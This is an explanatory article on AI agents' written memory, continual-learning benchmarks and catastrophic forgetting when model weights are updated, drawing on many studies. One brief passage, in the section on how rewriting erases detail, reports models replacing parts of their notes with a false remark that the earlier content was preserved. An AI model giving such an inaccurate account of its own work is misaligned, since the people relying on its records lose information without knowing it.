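Reflexion's critiques help with one task at a time. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) kept a single set of notes for a whole series of problems. After each answer, the model judges its work without seeing the correct solution, then rewrites the notes to add useful methods and remove faulty ones. A second version also looks up the three most similar earlier problems and updates the notes before it answers.

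In the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers, GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles on its own and 99% with the cheat sheet. Early in the series, it wrote a short program that tried every combination, then saved the program and reused it on later puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have done the same but kept doing the arithmetic without a program, and improved only from 12% to 14%.

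On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, Claude went from 7 correct answers to 15 when it kept a cheat sheet of notes from earlier problems. It got 11 right with the system's instructions and an empty cheat sheet, so the notes account for only half of the improvement. With all the earlier problems and answers in its context instead, it got only 8 right, which suggests that selecting and condensing them helped.

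The notes also lowered some scores. GPT-4o's score on engineering questions fell from 53.2% to 44.0% with one version of the system. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, did worse on the 2024 competition with either version than without the system. Suzgun and colleagues think that small models produce too few correct solutions to fill the notes with good advice, and then have trouble using the notes they have.

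### Lessons from failures

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores lessons from both successful and failed attempts. A model judges whether the agent succeeded, then writes at most three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. The model is instructed to leave out the names of specific websites so that the lessons apply more widely. For a new task, the software finds the most similar earlier task and loads its lessons. The agent must consider at each step whether to use them.

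Using lessons from earlier tasks raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on 684 simulated website tasks from 40.5% to 48.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 46.7% to 53.9%. Pro also improved from 54.0% to 57.4% at fixing bugs in real software. On the shopping tasks, Flash scored 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% when the system also learned from failures. An older method that stored general routines fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when it included failures. Failures therefore seem to help only if the system works out what went wrong.

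The researchers also had the agent attempt each task five times and compare the attempts before writing its lessons. This raised Flash's overall success rate to 51.8%. Comparing attempts makes it easier to see which step mattered, but the agent must be able to repeat the task safely, as it can in a simulated shop. An agent that made five real hotel bookings would have to cancel four of them.

### One failed booking in two designs

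Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel room from 3 May 2027. The agent types "3 May 2027" into the form, which accepts only "2027-05-03". The page reloads without an error message, and the agent keeps pressing "Search" until it runs out of steps.

Reflexion can detect this failure with a simple rule that stops the agent when it has repeated an action and got the same response more than three times. The model might then write, "I kept pressing Search, but the form had not accepted my date. Next time I will enter 2027-05-03." The agent tries again and books the room.

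In ReasoningBank, a model would judge that the attempt had failed and might write a lesson called "Check the format of a rejected entry", with the explanation "If a form reloads without moving on, look for an example beside each field and match its format before submitting again."

| Later task | Reflexion | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|
| The same booking again | The agent knows the exact format | The agent knows to look for the format |
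| A different booking on the same site | The critique would help, but the system was designed for retries of one task | The lesson probably loads, but the agent has to find the format again |
| A booking on another site | The critique could mislead the agent if someone copied it over | The lesson probably loads and helps |
| An expense claim with a date field | The system has no critique for this task | The lesson would help, but a search for similar tasks may miss it |

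### How rewriting erases detail

A system that rewrites all its notes after each task can accidentally lose details, such as an exact date format. Suzgun and colleagues noticed that models sometimes replaced part of their notes, called a cheat sheet, with a remark that the earlier content was preserved. That content was then lost, because the model had only the new version to work from next time.

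*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more dramatic case with Dynamic Cheatsheet. After 60 rounds, the agent's notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and its accuracy was 66.7%. In the next round, the model rewrote the notes in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes. The researchers call this context collapse. This single case doesn't show how often such collapses happen.

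Their own system, ACE, avoids complete rewrites by storing each lesson as a separate item. One copy of the model attempts the task and reports which items helped or misled it. Another works out lessons from the attempt, and a third turns them into new or revised items. Ordinary code then adds these to the list and updates the counts of how often each item helped or did harm. It can also remove near-duplicates. A lesson about a date format, for example, therefore stays unchanged unless the system specifically edits or removes it.

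On AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve everyday apps such as email, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4%. The score reached 57.2% when ACE had no correct answers to learn from during practice and relied on signals such as whether the agent's code ran. ACE also improved results with several other models, including GPT-5.1.

### Keeping the notes from filling the context

ACE preserves details, but its notes keep growing, and the model reads all of them for every task. Dorovatas and colleagues see this as a general dilemma for systems with frozen weights, whose stores either grow without limit or compress experience so heavily that they may lose something important.

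In October 2026, Farhat and colleagues treated written memory as a way of optimising a model's context. A memory system changes this text instead of the model's weights, so each new lesson is like one training step. The comparison is loose, because the model has no gradient to follow when it writes a lesson and can only guess which change will help.

If each of N tasks adds a note of up to B tokens to a context that started with L tokens, the context can grow to

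L + N × B

If the system instead loads at most K notes of B tokens each for each task, the notes take up no more than K × B tokens, however many tasks came before. Suppose an agent writes one 100-token note per task. After 1,000 tasks, the notes total 100,000 tokens, and an agent that reads all its notes every time will have processed about 50 million tokens of them. An agent that loads at most 12 notes per task will have processed about 1.2 million.

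Their system, GraphMemory, stores lessons much as ACE does but also records links between lessons that were useful together. The model reads a short index and picks up to six lessons. The software then follows the links and loads at most 12 lessons in total. It prefers links with a better record, calculated as

(helpful uses + 1) / (all helpful and harmful uses + 2)

A new link scores 1/2, and a link with three helpful uses and one harmful use scores 4/6. One weakness of this formula is that it counts old evidence as much as new. A link that helped 40 times and then did harm five times because a website had changed would still score 41/47, or 87%.

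GraphMemory used 81–85% fewer tokens than ACE to build its notes, but models using it were not always as accurate. On a financial calculation test, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 81% with GraphMemory and 85% with ACE, a difference of only 8 questions out of 200. Another model scored slightly higher with GraphMemory. On a test of labelling figures in company accounts, Haiku stayed at its starting score of 75% with GraphMemory and reached 78% with ACE.

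The index still grows with every lesson, though much more slowly than the full notes would. Choosing lessons also took time, so each test question took about 1.8 times as long as with ACE. And ACE costs less to run than you would expect from its token counts. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests with GPT-5.1, 92% of the input came from the cache, which cut input costs by 83%.

### Who decides whether a task succeeded?

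The booking agent could detect that it had failed. Suppose instead that the agent enters "03/05/2027" to mean 3 May, and the form accepts it but treats it as 5 March. The site confirms the booking, and a model that checks the final page may well count it as a success. The system would then store a lesson that produces more wrong bookings.

Zhang and colleagues found that keeping notes can lower a model's accuracy when feedback is poor. On the account-labelling test, which has 139 possible labels, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7% without notes. When it kept notes as it went along, but saw neither the correct labels nor any other sign of its mistakes, it scored 67.3% with ACE and 68.3% with Dynamic Cheatsheet. Seeing the correct label after each answer raised its score with ACE to 76.7%.

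ReasoningBank seems less sensitive to wrong verdicts. On the shopping tasks its judge was right only 72.7% of the time, yet the agent still improved. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different quality, results hardly varied between 70% and 90% accuracy, though a perfect judge gave the best results. One possible reason is that ReasoningBank loads lessons from only one earlier task, so a bad lesson affects fewer new tasks than it would in ACE's shared list. The agent can also reject the lesson before acting on it.

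Code is easier to check because the system can run it, whereas an editor's assistant has no equivalent test for whether a paragraph sounds smug. Voyager added programs to its library only after they worked in the game, although GPT-4 still decided whether they had achieved the goal.

### How general should a lesson be?

ReasoningBank's instructions favour general lessons, whereas Zhang and colleagues argue for keeping the details. They think that people often benefit from concise rules, but that a language model does better with a long list from which it can pick what it needs. Both systems outperformed agents without notes, so either approach can work.

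The best length for an agent's notes probably depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single rule may be enough for the Game of 24, and that some question-answering tasks need only brief instructions. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that adjusts the length of its notes to the task, and those notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens.

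The booking agent should store both the general advice and the site's exact format, and note where the format applies. The general advice should link to the attempts that support it, as the conclusions in *Generative Agents* did. If the advice later fails, the agent can check whether it came from ten websites or from one badly designed form.

### Sharing lessons among copies

If a thousand copies of the agent book hotels, only one should have to discover the date format, since they can all read the same notes. Patel expects copies to pool what they learn, and in this case they can do so without new weights.

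Writing to the same notes is harder. If two copies open the same file, each add a lesson and each save a complete new version, the last save erases the other copy's lesson. ACE avoids this by storing lessons as separate items, which lets the software merge additions from many attempts at once. It still has to deal with contradictions, such as two lessons that give different date formats because each came from a different country's version of the site.

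Notes can also help a different agent. AutoGPT, another agent based on GPT-4, had failed all 12 attempts at the tasks in the new Minecraft world. When Wang and colleagues gave it Voyager's library, it succeeded in four. Moving notes between models is less reliable. Suzgun and colleagues got mixed results, and warn that a small model may be unable to interpret a larger model's advice.

Sharing lessons between copies also spreads mistakes. If one copy records the 5 March booking as a success, all the others may start entering dates the same way. A system could keep a new lesson private until several copies have confirmed it, but this would also delay useful lessons. Some lessons, such as the editor's rule about numbers, should stay within one publishing house.

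### Training a model to manage its memory

In most of these systems, people wrote the rules for handling memory. For example, they set MemGPT to warn the model when its context window is 70% full and ReasoningBank to load lessons from one earlier task. Dorovatas and colleagues point out that a model could learn such rules instead.

One way to teach a model to manage its memory is reinforcement learning on tasks that require it to save, find or discard information. Ouyang and colleagues mention MemAgent and MEM1, both from 2025, as examples. *Context Language Models* (2026) cites two more recent examples: Agentic Memory, which learns to manage short-term and long-term memory together, and Autocompact, which learns when a coding agent should compact its context.

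The main difficulty is working out which memory decision deserves the reward. A note about a website's date format may not matter until the agent returns to the site weeks later, after hundreds of other decisions. Developers can shorten the delay in practice tasks, but a model may then learn to save only what will be useful soon.

A model's trained note-taking habits stay fixed after release. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* describes a way to improve note-taking by changing only text. One agent revises the instructions for building notes, and another follows them and learns from attempts at the task. On its practice tasks, the system reached higher accuracy than ACE with about a fifth as many attempts. Its notes also lost less of their value than ACE's when a weaker model used them.

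## Do agents with written memory improve with practice?

Agents with written memory improve with practice when later tasks depend on what they discovered in earlier ones. In tests from 2026, memory raised scores by about 1 to about 50 points on a 100-point scale. A plain record of past attempts often helped as much as an elaborate memory system, and some systems made agents perform worse the longer they ran.

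### What a fair test needs

Suppose the publishing house gives its assistant 40 chapters to edit, one after another, and checks what share of the house-style points it gets right. These are made-up results for three copies of the same model:

| Chapters | With its own notes | With no memory of earlier chapters | With complete records of earlier chapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 52% | 50% | 53% |
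| 11–20 | 60% | 57% | 63% |
| 21–30 | 67% | 62% | 70% |
| 31–40 | 72% | 66% | 75% |

The assistant with notes improves by 20 points, and the copy without memory improves by 16 on the same chapters, so the later chapters must have been easier. By the end, the assistant with notes scores only 6 points higher than this copy. The copy with complete records does better still, which suggests that the notes left out something useful. Without the memoryless copy for comparison, the whole 20-point gain would look like learning. Learning could also go unnoticed, because if the later chapters had been harder, the assistant could have learned a lot while its score stayed flat.

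Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measure the gain from memory as a share of the room for improvement:

gain = (score with memory − score without memory) / (maximum score − score without memory)

For the last ten chapters, this is (72 − 66) / (100 − 66), or about 18%.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends two more controls. One is an agent that can search a fixed set of documents, which shows whether experience adds anything to an ordinary retrieval store. The other is an agent with the same amount of computation as the memory system, since a system that calls the model three times per task may do better simply because of the extra calls.

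The test also needs new tasks at the end to separate skill from recall. *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the agent builds its memory on one stream of tasks, and researchers then freeze the memory and test the agent on others. *EvoWeave* (2026) adds precautions against leaks: every system starts with an empty memory, no task appears twice, and the official scores never enter the memory.

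Notes can make an agent worse at some tasks even when its average score rises. If notes help with eight chapters and hurt five, the net gain of three doesn't show the five losses. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) therefore counts tasks gained and tasks lost separately.

### Earlier benchmarks, and one with a missing control

StreamBench (2024) was an early test of learning over a stream of tasks. In the version that *Use and Disuse* (2026) describes, the agent finds out after each task whether it was right and what the correct answer was. On medical diagnosis problems, three memory systems kept improving as the stream grew to 300 tasks. Later benchmarks include LifelongAgentBench (2025), which uses related database and operating system tasks, and Evo-Memory (2025), which tests how agents update their memory over a stream.

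Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object in *Learn2Play Bench* that models may already know the rules of many such tasks from training, so an agent that improves may be recovering old knowledge.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses more realistic work, with 120 series of five linked professional assignments. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the assignments with one attempt at each, and 47.7% when it got feedback and a second attempt after a failure. These figures don't show how much the system learned, because a second attempt can raise the score even if the system learns nothing lasting. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring learning would require a matching run with the memory reset before each series.

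### How much does memory add?

*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. It introduces 18 simulated environments in which an agent must find out where things are and which rules apply, then use this knowledge in 16 to 32 tasks. Looking things up uses part of a limited budget, so an agent that starts afresh each time cannot rediscover everything. With memory, scores out of 100 rose from 22 to 74 for Kimi K3 and from 25 to 74 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

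The researchers chose budgets that would make memory matter, so these figures show its value when rediscovery uses much of the budget. The agents could also search their past work, so the gain didn't come only from their notes.

Asawa and colleagues tested agents in six fields. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names, and scores higher if it needs fewer exploratory queries. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the complete history in its context, achieved 25.4% of the possible improvement over the same model without memory. It had learned something useful about sales forecasting by the third task, but it learned very little about playing poker or working in an unfamiliar codebase.

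*AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller gains. It tested five memory methods with three models on 50 tasks from each of six existing benchmarks, including software bugs, web research and exam questions. The agents never saw the correct answers, so they relied on signs such as error messages and their own judgement. Memory raised the average score by 0.75 to 1.37 points, depending on how the tasks were arranged.

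In a set of 50 tasks, each task is worth 2 points, so these gains are small. Memory did help in 34 of 45 runs when each benchmark had its own memory, but Yan and colleagues give only one baseline score per model, and a baseline that was low by chance could explain some of those improvements.

The studies' results probably differ because agents in Huang and colleagues' environments repeatedly need facts they have already discovered. Bugs in different programs have less in common, and the model already knows general methods for fixing them. An editor's job has some of both, since house conventions come up in every book but the solution to one clumsy paragraph may not help with the next.

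### Do elaborate systems beat plain records?

Li and colleagues wrote 20 text games with unfamiliar rules. In one, stealing a coworker's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Agents played each game five or ten times. The table gives their average scores out of 100 with different kinds of memory.

| What the agent keeps between attempts | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 | 36.6 |
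| Complete records | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Critiques (Reflexion) | 40.4 | 48.8 |
| General lessons (ReasoningBank) | 40.1 | 45.3 |
| Routines from successful attempts (Agent Workflow Memory) | 37.0 | 37.8 |
| A guiding prompt and a small program, both revised after each attempt (EvoTest) | 48.0 | 51.3 |

No system beat complete records when using Kimi K3, but two did when using Opus 5. Written lessons can also discourage useful experiments. After one combination of ingredients failed to produce a gem, EvoTest added a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked.

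Opus 5 did better still in Claude Code, averaging 62.3. General-purpose harnesses like this let the model decide when to review earlier feedback, but also when to run a calculation or check a plan, so better memory may explain only part of the improvement.

The leading models now learn these games about as well as the best human players. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0 in OpenCode, another coding harness. Between 21 and 30 students played each game, and the best student at each averaged 53.5. The students' best single attempts scored 84.3, slightly above the models' best of 81.8, which Opus 5 reached in Claude Code.

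Asawa and colleagues also found that the complete history was hard to beat. With GPT-5.4, it produced a gain of 20.1%, while Mem0, a system that extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, produced 20.2%. A notepad that the model rewrote produced only 7.8%. ACE, which keeps an itemised list of lessons, produced 8.6% and cost $62.80 per run, compared with $18.40 for the complete history. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), memory systems can also fail to help or even do harm on several other benchmarks.

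Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested whether practice helps with new tasks. They gave agents based on three open models ten rounds of practice at simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments, then froze their memories and set them tasks they had not practised. Averaged over all nine combinations of model and environment, the success rates were:

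| Memory | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| Stored lessons | 49.0% |
| Stored lessons and records of past attempts | 49.3% |
| Records of past attempts | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary guidance written for each task when useful | 59.9% |

Wang and colleagues designed the last system themselves. It searches the records for similar attempts, may have the model write advice based on them, and discards the advice after the task. The results suggest that drawing lessons from experience is useful but storing them can be harmful.

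Complete histories worked well in these tests partly because the streams were short. Asawa and colleagues' streams were mostly a few dozen tasks long. Six months of an editor's work would not fit in today's context windows, so an agent would have to search its records instead.

### How agents repeat stored mistakes

Memory can keep an agent from repeating an approach that didn't work. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes a long programming task in which GPT-5.5 found that one approach helped little, then tried it again after researchers erased its memory. But memory can also keep an agent committed to a wrong conclusion that it would have reconsidered if it had started fresh.

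Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that agents tend to copy what they did before when a new task resembles a stored one. If the stored attempt was wrong, the agent often repeats the mistake, then stores it again as a new example. They compared four ways of choosing what to store, using GPT-4o mini for three jobs:

| What the memory contains | Questions about medical records | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
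|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Those examples and every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those examples and attempts that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those examples and attempts that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that learned nothing new. Reliable feedback produced the best results in all three jobs. Using a model's approval instead nearly doubled accuracy on medical records, but the driving agent performed worse than it did with the fixed examples. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes and judge them better.

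Deleting a bad lesson may not stop an agent from learning it again. Suppose the booking agent stored a lesson from its mistaken 5 March booking and followed it in later bookings. If someone deletes the lesson, the records still list those later bookings as successes, so the agent may draw the same lesson from them. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. They found links between old and new lessons that fit this explanation but don't prove it.

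An agent's notes can get worse even when the feedback is correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles that it had already solved without memory. The model revised its notes after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it could solve only about 53% of the puzzles with its notes. When it wrote notes on all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one.

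The researchers repeated the test ten times on a larger set of 33 puzzles, and accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% with it. Models often combined lessons from different kinds of puzzle or left out the conditions under which a lesson applied.

In another test on such puzzles, the model was 43.2% accurate when it continually rewrote its lessons, 70.0% when it could only add lessons and did not see the old ones while writing, and 76.6% when it kept the original solutions without summarising them. This is a reason for the publishing house to keep the editor's marked-up pages even after the assistant has turned them into rules.

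### Similar and varied tasks

Agents usually learn more from a run of similar tasks. *LifeMem* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini scored 44.1 when similar tasks were grouped and 39.6 when tasks came in random order. Holding back a few records of each kind and storing them together raised the random-order score to 41.6.

Whether agents improve with practice depends on how they use their notes. In Yan and colleagues' tests, ACE added its accumulated lessons to the context for every task. It gained 2.3 points when each of the six benchmarks had its own memory, but lost 1.3 when tasks from all six were mixed. A-Mem, which retrieves only the notes that seem relevant, gained about 2 points in both cases. A publishing house that uses one assistant for cookery books and contracts should therefore either keep separate notes for each or have the assistant retrieve only the relevant ones.

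### Strong models, weak models and shared notes

A model has to be fairly capable before practice helps. In Huang and colleagues' environments, adding memory raised the score of the small Qwen3.5-9B from 0.5 to 0.9 and that of the larger and newer Qwen3.8-27B from 20 to 62.

The strongest model doesn't always gain the most from memory. In Yan and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest baseline and gained 1.2 points with memory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 2.4. GPT-5.4, which had the lowest baseline, lost about half a point. The researchers suggest that a strong model has less left to learn from these tasks.

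One model can use notes written by another, but it matters which model maintains them. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write notes on household tasks, then had the much smaller GPT-5 nano update them. Three Qwen models that used the notes all got worse as the updates accumulated, so the notes themselves were probably at fault. A company that uses a strong model to write its notes could lose the benefit by having a cheaper model maintain them.

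This experiment doesn't show whether a weak model does better with a strong model's notes than with its own. To find out, researchers would have to get several models to write notes from the same experience, then test every model with every set of notes. The best memory system may also depend on the model. A-Mem was the best of Yan and colleagues' five methods for GPT-5.4 and the worst for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

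### How soon do the gains level off?

In Farhat and colleagues' tests on company accounts and financial calculations, Claude Haiku 4.5 with ACE did best after 200 to 300 practice examples. Its results then levelled off or declined as its notes approached their 80,000-token limit. With GraphMemory, which loads only selected lessons, the model improved more slowly and did best after 500 to 700 examples. Practice raised its accuracy on new financial calculations by 15 points with ACE and 11 with GraphMemory.

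Zhang and colleagues found earlier peaks and steeper declines. In one test of online shopping, routines drawn from 8 examples gave a success rate of 64%. With 128 examples, the rate fell to 20%, the same as without memory. They also let coding agents manage their own notes on visual puzzles, with full freedom to revise or delete them:

| Model | Without memory | At its best | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
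| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The peaks are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best result from each run afterwards. By the end, only Sonnet 5 still performed better with its notes than without them. Adding irrelevant text until the prompt reached about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points, so the length of the notes did not cause the decline.

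### Do the lessons carry over?

Li and colleagues tested whether agents could still apply a game's rules when the characters, objects or layout changed at each attempt. Opus 5 improved by 3.5 points per attempt, compared with 4.1 when nothing changed. Sonnet 5's improvement fell more, from 4.9 points per attempt when nothing changed to 2.2. In a game about pleasing bosses, Opus 5 applied what it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, whereas Sonnet 5 tested each boss's preferences from scratch.

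Agents have more trouble when the facts change without warning. Kimi K3 averaged 74 in Huang and colleagues' environments but 39 on the first task after a change. After that task, no model had correctly recorded more than 38% of the new information on average. For example, an assistant might find the publishing house's new manuscript folder but leave the old location in its notes.

There is little evidence that lessons from one kind of task help with another. When Yan and colleagues' agents carried one memory through all six benchmarks in turn, they gained 0.75 points on average, compared with 1.37 when they kept a separate memory for each. If lessons from one benchmark had helped with the next, the shared memory should have produced the larger gain. But the gap is small and the benchmarks have little in common, so this doesn't rule out transfer between closely related jobs, such as editing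 novels and editing memoirs.

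## What happens when a deployed model's weights are updated?

Training a deployed model on new experience can give it lasting knowledge, but it often damages what the model already knew. In one 2026 experiment, a small model's score on unrelated questions fell from 81% to 62% after it learned twenty facts in a row. Frequent weight updates have worked commercially in the coding tool Cursor, but its first system of this kind had one narrow goal and over 400 million requests a day to learn from.

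### Why new training damages old knowledge

Catastrophic forgetting happens because old and new knowledge share the same weights, and gradient descent adjusts those weights to fit only the current training examples. For example, a model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, might predict w₁a + w₂b from two inputs, a and b. It has learned to output 2 for the inputs (1, 1), and both its weights are 1. It is then trained to output 3 for (1, 0). At first it predicts 1, so training raises w₁ to 3 but doesn't change w₂, because b is 0. The model now gets the new example right, but it outputs 4 for (1, 1) instead of 2.

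The weights (3, −1) would get both examples right. Training doesn't find them because nothing in the new example shows that w₂ should fall. If training alternated between the two examples, it would find these weights. This is the idea behind replay, which mixes old data into the new training. According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), replaying pre-training data greatly reduces forgetting, and a language model can itself generate an approximation of that data. Smaller training steps also help, but training then needs many more steps.

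Some new lessons leave old answers unchanged. If the new example had shown that (1, −1) should give 4, training would have raised w₁ and lowered w₂ by the same amount, and the old answer would have stayed at 2. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that new lessons interfere less with old ones in wider networks, which is one reason larger models forget less. Developers already train models in several stages on very different data, and this wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before. *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) also found that large pre-trained models resist forgetting much better than networks that start from random weights.

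So forgetting is not an absolute barrier. But those training stages use large, varied data sets, whereas one editor's corrections are few and similar. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) consider such small, narrow data especially likely to damage a model. They also point out that replay becomes less practical as a model gains experience, because it has more to rehearse.

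A network that trains on one task after another can also gradually lose its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One cause is that some of its units stop responding to any input, so training can no longer adjust them. Continual backprop, which Sutton and Javed worked on, regularly resets a small share of the least useful units to random values. This should help a network keep learning, but it is less obvious how it would protect old knowledge in a large language model. Sutton nevertheless told Sequoia Capital that the ideas behind it could cure forgetting completely.

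According to Baseten (2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, argues that a memory points to patterns elsewhere in the network rather than containing the information itself, and that continual learning keeps changing those patterns. For example, one part of a network might send signal X for "danger", and another part might have learned what X means. If the first part then learns to send Y instead, the second will no longer detect the danger signal.

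In the September discussion *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked for the most likely technical reason why superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. Millidge answered that models might fail to generalise how they learn, and that continual learning might also prove extremely hard. He thought this outcome unlikely. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, agreed and added that progress could stall wherever models have poor judgement or can't check their own work.

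### Twenty facts in a row

Charlie O'Neill, the third guest in that discussion, has tested how well facts survive repeated updates. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026), he, Kirkby and colleagues taught the small open model Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when its temperature falls below −10°C. For each fact, they trained a small set of extra weights and merged it into the model before moving on to the next.

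In one version, the training data repeated the fact in two fixed formats. In the other, 24 varied examples reworded it, asked questions about it, described its consequences and contrasted it with common knowledge. The test questions required the model to use the facts as well as recall them. For example, would a Zorvathine vessel stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen? (No, the cold would melt it.)

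After training on the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples. On a second set of facts, the figures were 3% and 37%. The original model scored 91% with the relevant fact in its prompt, but its answers were marked more leniently.

The researchers then taught a model one fact, followed by ten others, and varied the training for each part. The table shows how often the model could still answer questions about the first fact.

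| Training for the first fact | Later facts taught as repeated statements | Later facts taught with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the model retained the first fact depended on how the researchers taught the later ones, not on how well they had taught the first. So whether an assistant keeps the editor's rule about numbers could depend on how carefully a developer prepares next month's training data.

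Much of the forgotten material was still in the weights. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact. It still assigned a statement of that fact a much higher probability than the original model did, and typically kept 69% of the increase that training had produced. Its wrong answers often contained something from a later fact. The model seems to have lost the ability to retrieve the old fact rather than the fact itself, which fits Millidge's argument about pointers.

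The updates also damaged the model's general abilities. With the better method, which used varied examples, its score on questions covering mathematics, general knowledge and following a format fell from 81% to 62%. Keeping the updates for different facts mathematically separate made little difference to how well the model retained the invented facts.

A careful developer could probably get better results than the researchers did. Most of the facts contradicted what the model already knew, and the researchers trained it only on material about the new fact, with no replay. The varied examples also changed the weights less overall, which may explain part of their advantage. The models tested had 4 or 8 billion weights, far fewer than the leading ones. Still, twenty facts are very few, and an editor could easily mention that many in a morning.

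### Updating the weights while reading

In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) tested a method that needs no specially prepared data. The model reads a document in short chunks, predicts the tokens in each chunk, and then takes one training step on that chunk. It can see only about the last 2,000 tokens, so earlier text can affect it only through the changed weights. The weights return to their original values before the next document.

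The updates made models better at predicting text. For models with standard attention, prediction error fell by 5–8% over a book. One of them, Qwen3-1.7B, predicted books better with updates than with frozen weights and a context of 32,000 tokens. Models that combine standard attention with fixed-size state layers improved by less than 1%, because that state already adapts to the text.

But the updates didn't help models answer questions about text that had left the window:

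| Task | Model | Whole document in context | Only the end in context | Only the end, after updates on the whole document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding planted items in 4,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 84% | 32% | 31% |
| Finding planted items in 16,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 81% | 18% | 18% |
| Using a fact from a long text | Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 23% | 23% |
| Classifying US Supreme Court opinions | Qwen3.8-27B | 65% | 40% | 40% |
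| Checking claims against a contract | Qwen3.8-27B | 69% | 61% | 60% |

Saka's explanation is that a few training steps shift a model's output towards the document's vocabulary and style, but do not link a question to a particular passage. An assistant that worked this way might adopt a novelist's tone but lose the editor's request as soon as that request left the context window.

Saka also tried to store particular facts by training on them repeatedly. After Qwen3-4B trained on 30 facts, its score on school mathematics fell from 86.5% to 48.5%. Most of the loss came from answers that lacked a required marker, but the score still fell from 86% to 72% when grading ignored the marker. The larger Qwen3.8-27B learned 100 facts and correctly answered 78% of rephrased questions laid out like its training data. In an ordinary chat format it answered only 30%, compared with 80% when the fact was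 in its prompt.

Training on behaviour worked much better. A model first classified groups of three numbers with a rule in its prompt, then learned to give the same answers without the rule. Over 100 trials, it did almost exactly as well as it had with the rule in context, and its general abilities declined little. A model trained on the text of a rule instead could recite the rule perfectly but applied it no better than chance. For the editor's assistant, pages of corrected numerals should therefore be better training data than a sentence stating her rule.

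### Methods that forget less

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the most common way to limit what an update can change. It leaves each original weight matrix W alone and adds a correction:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a scaling factor, and B and A are two thin matrices that together contain far fewer numbers than W. Schulman (2025) argues in *LoRA Without Regret* that it seems wasteful to use a trillion bits of weights to store an update from a million or a billion bits of training data.

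Sparse memory fine-tuning restricts the update to a small set of memory slots. Lin and colleagues replaced one layer of a small model with a pool of a million slots, of which each token uses only a few. For each new fact, they updated the 500 slots used heavily for that fact but seldom for ordinary text. Updating every slot used for the fact caused more forgetting, because some of those slots also served general purposes such as grammar.

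They then taught models 1,000 facts in sequence. Scores on a separate set of questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory, though the models learned the new facts about equally well. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such memory layers to models after pre-training and also found little forgetting.

Models forget less when trained with reinforcement learning than when trained to imitate correct answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used each method to train small models on mathematics, science questions and tool use. At the same level of skill on the new task, the models rewarded for their own successful attempts kept their earlier abilities almost intact, while those trained by imitation lost a good deal. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports the same pattern.

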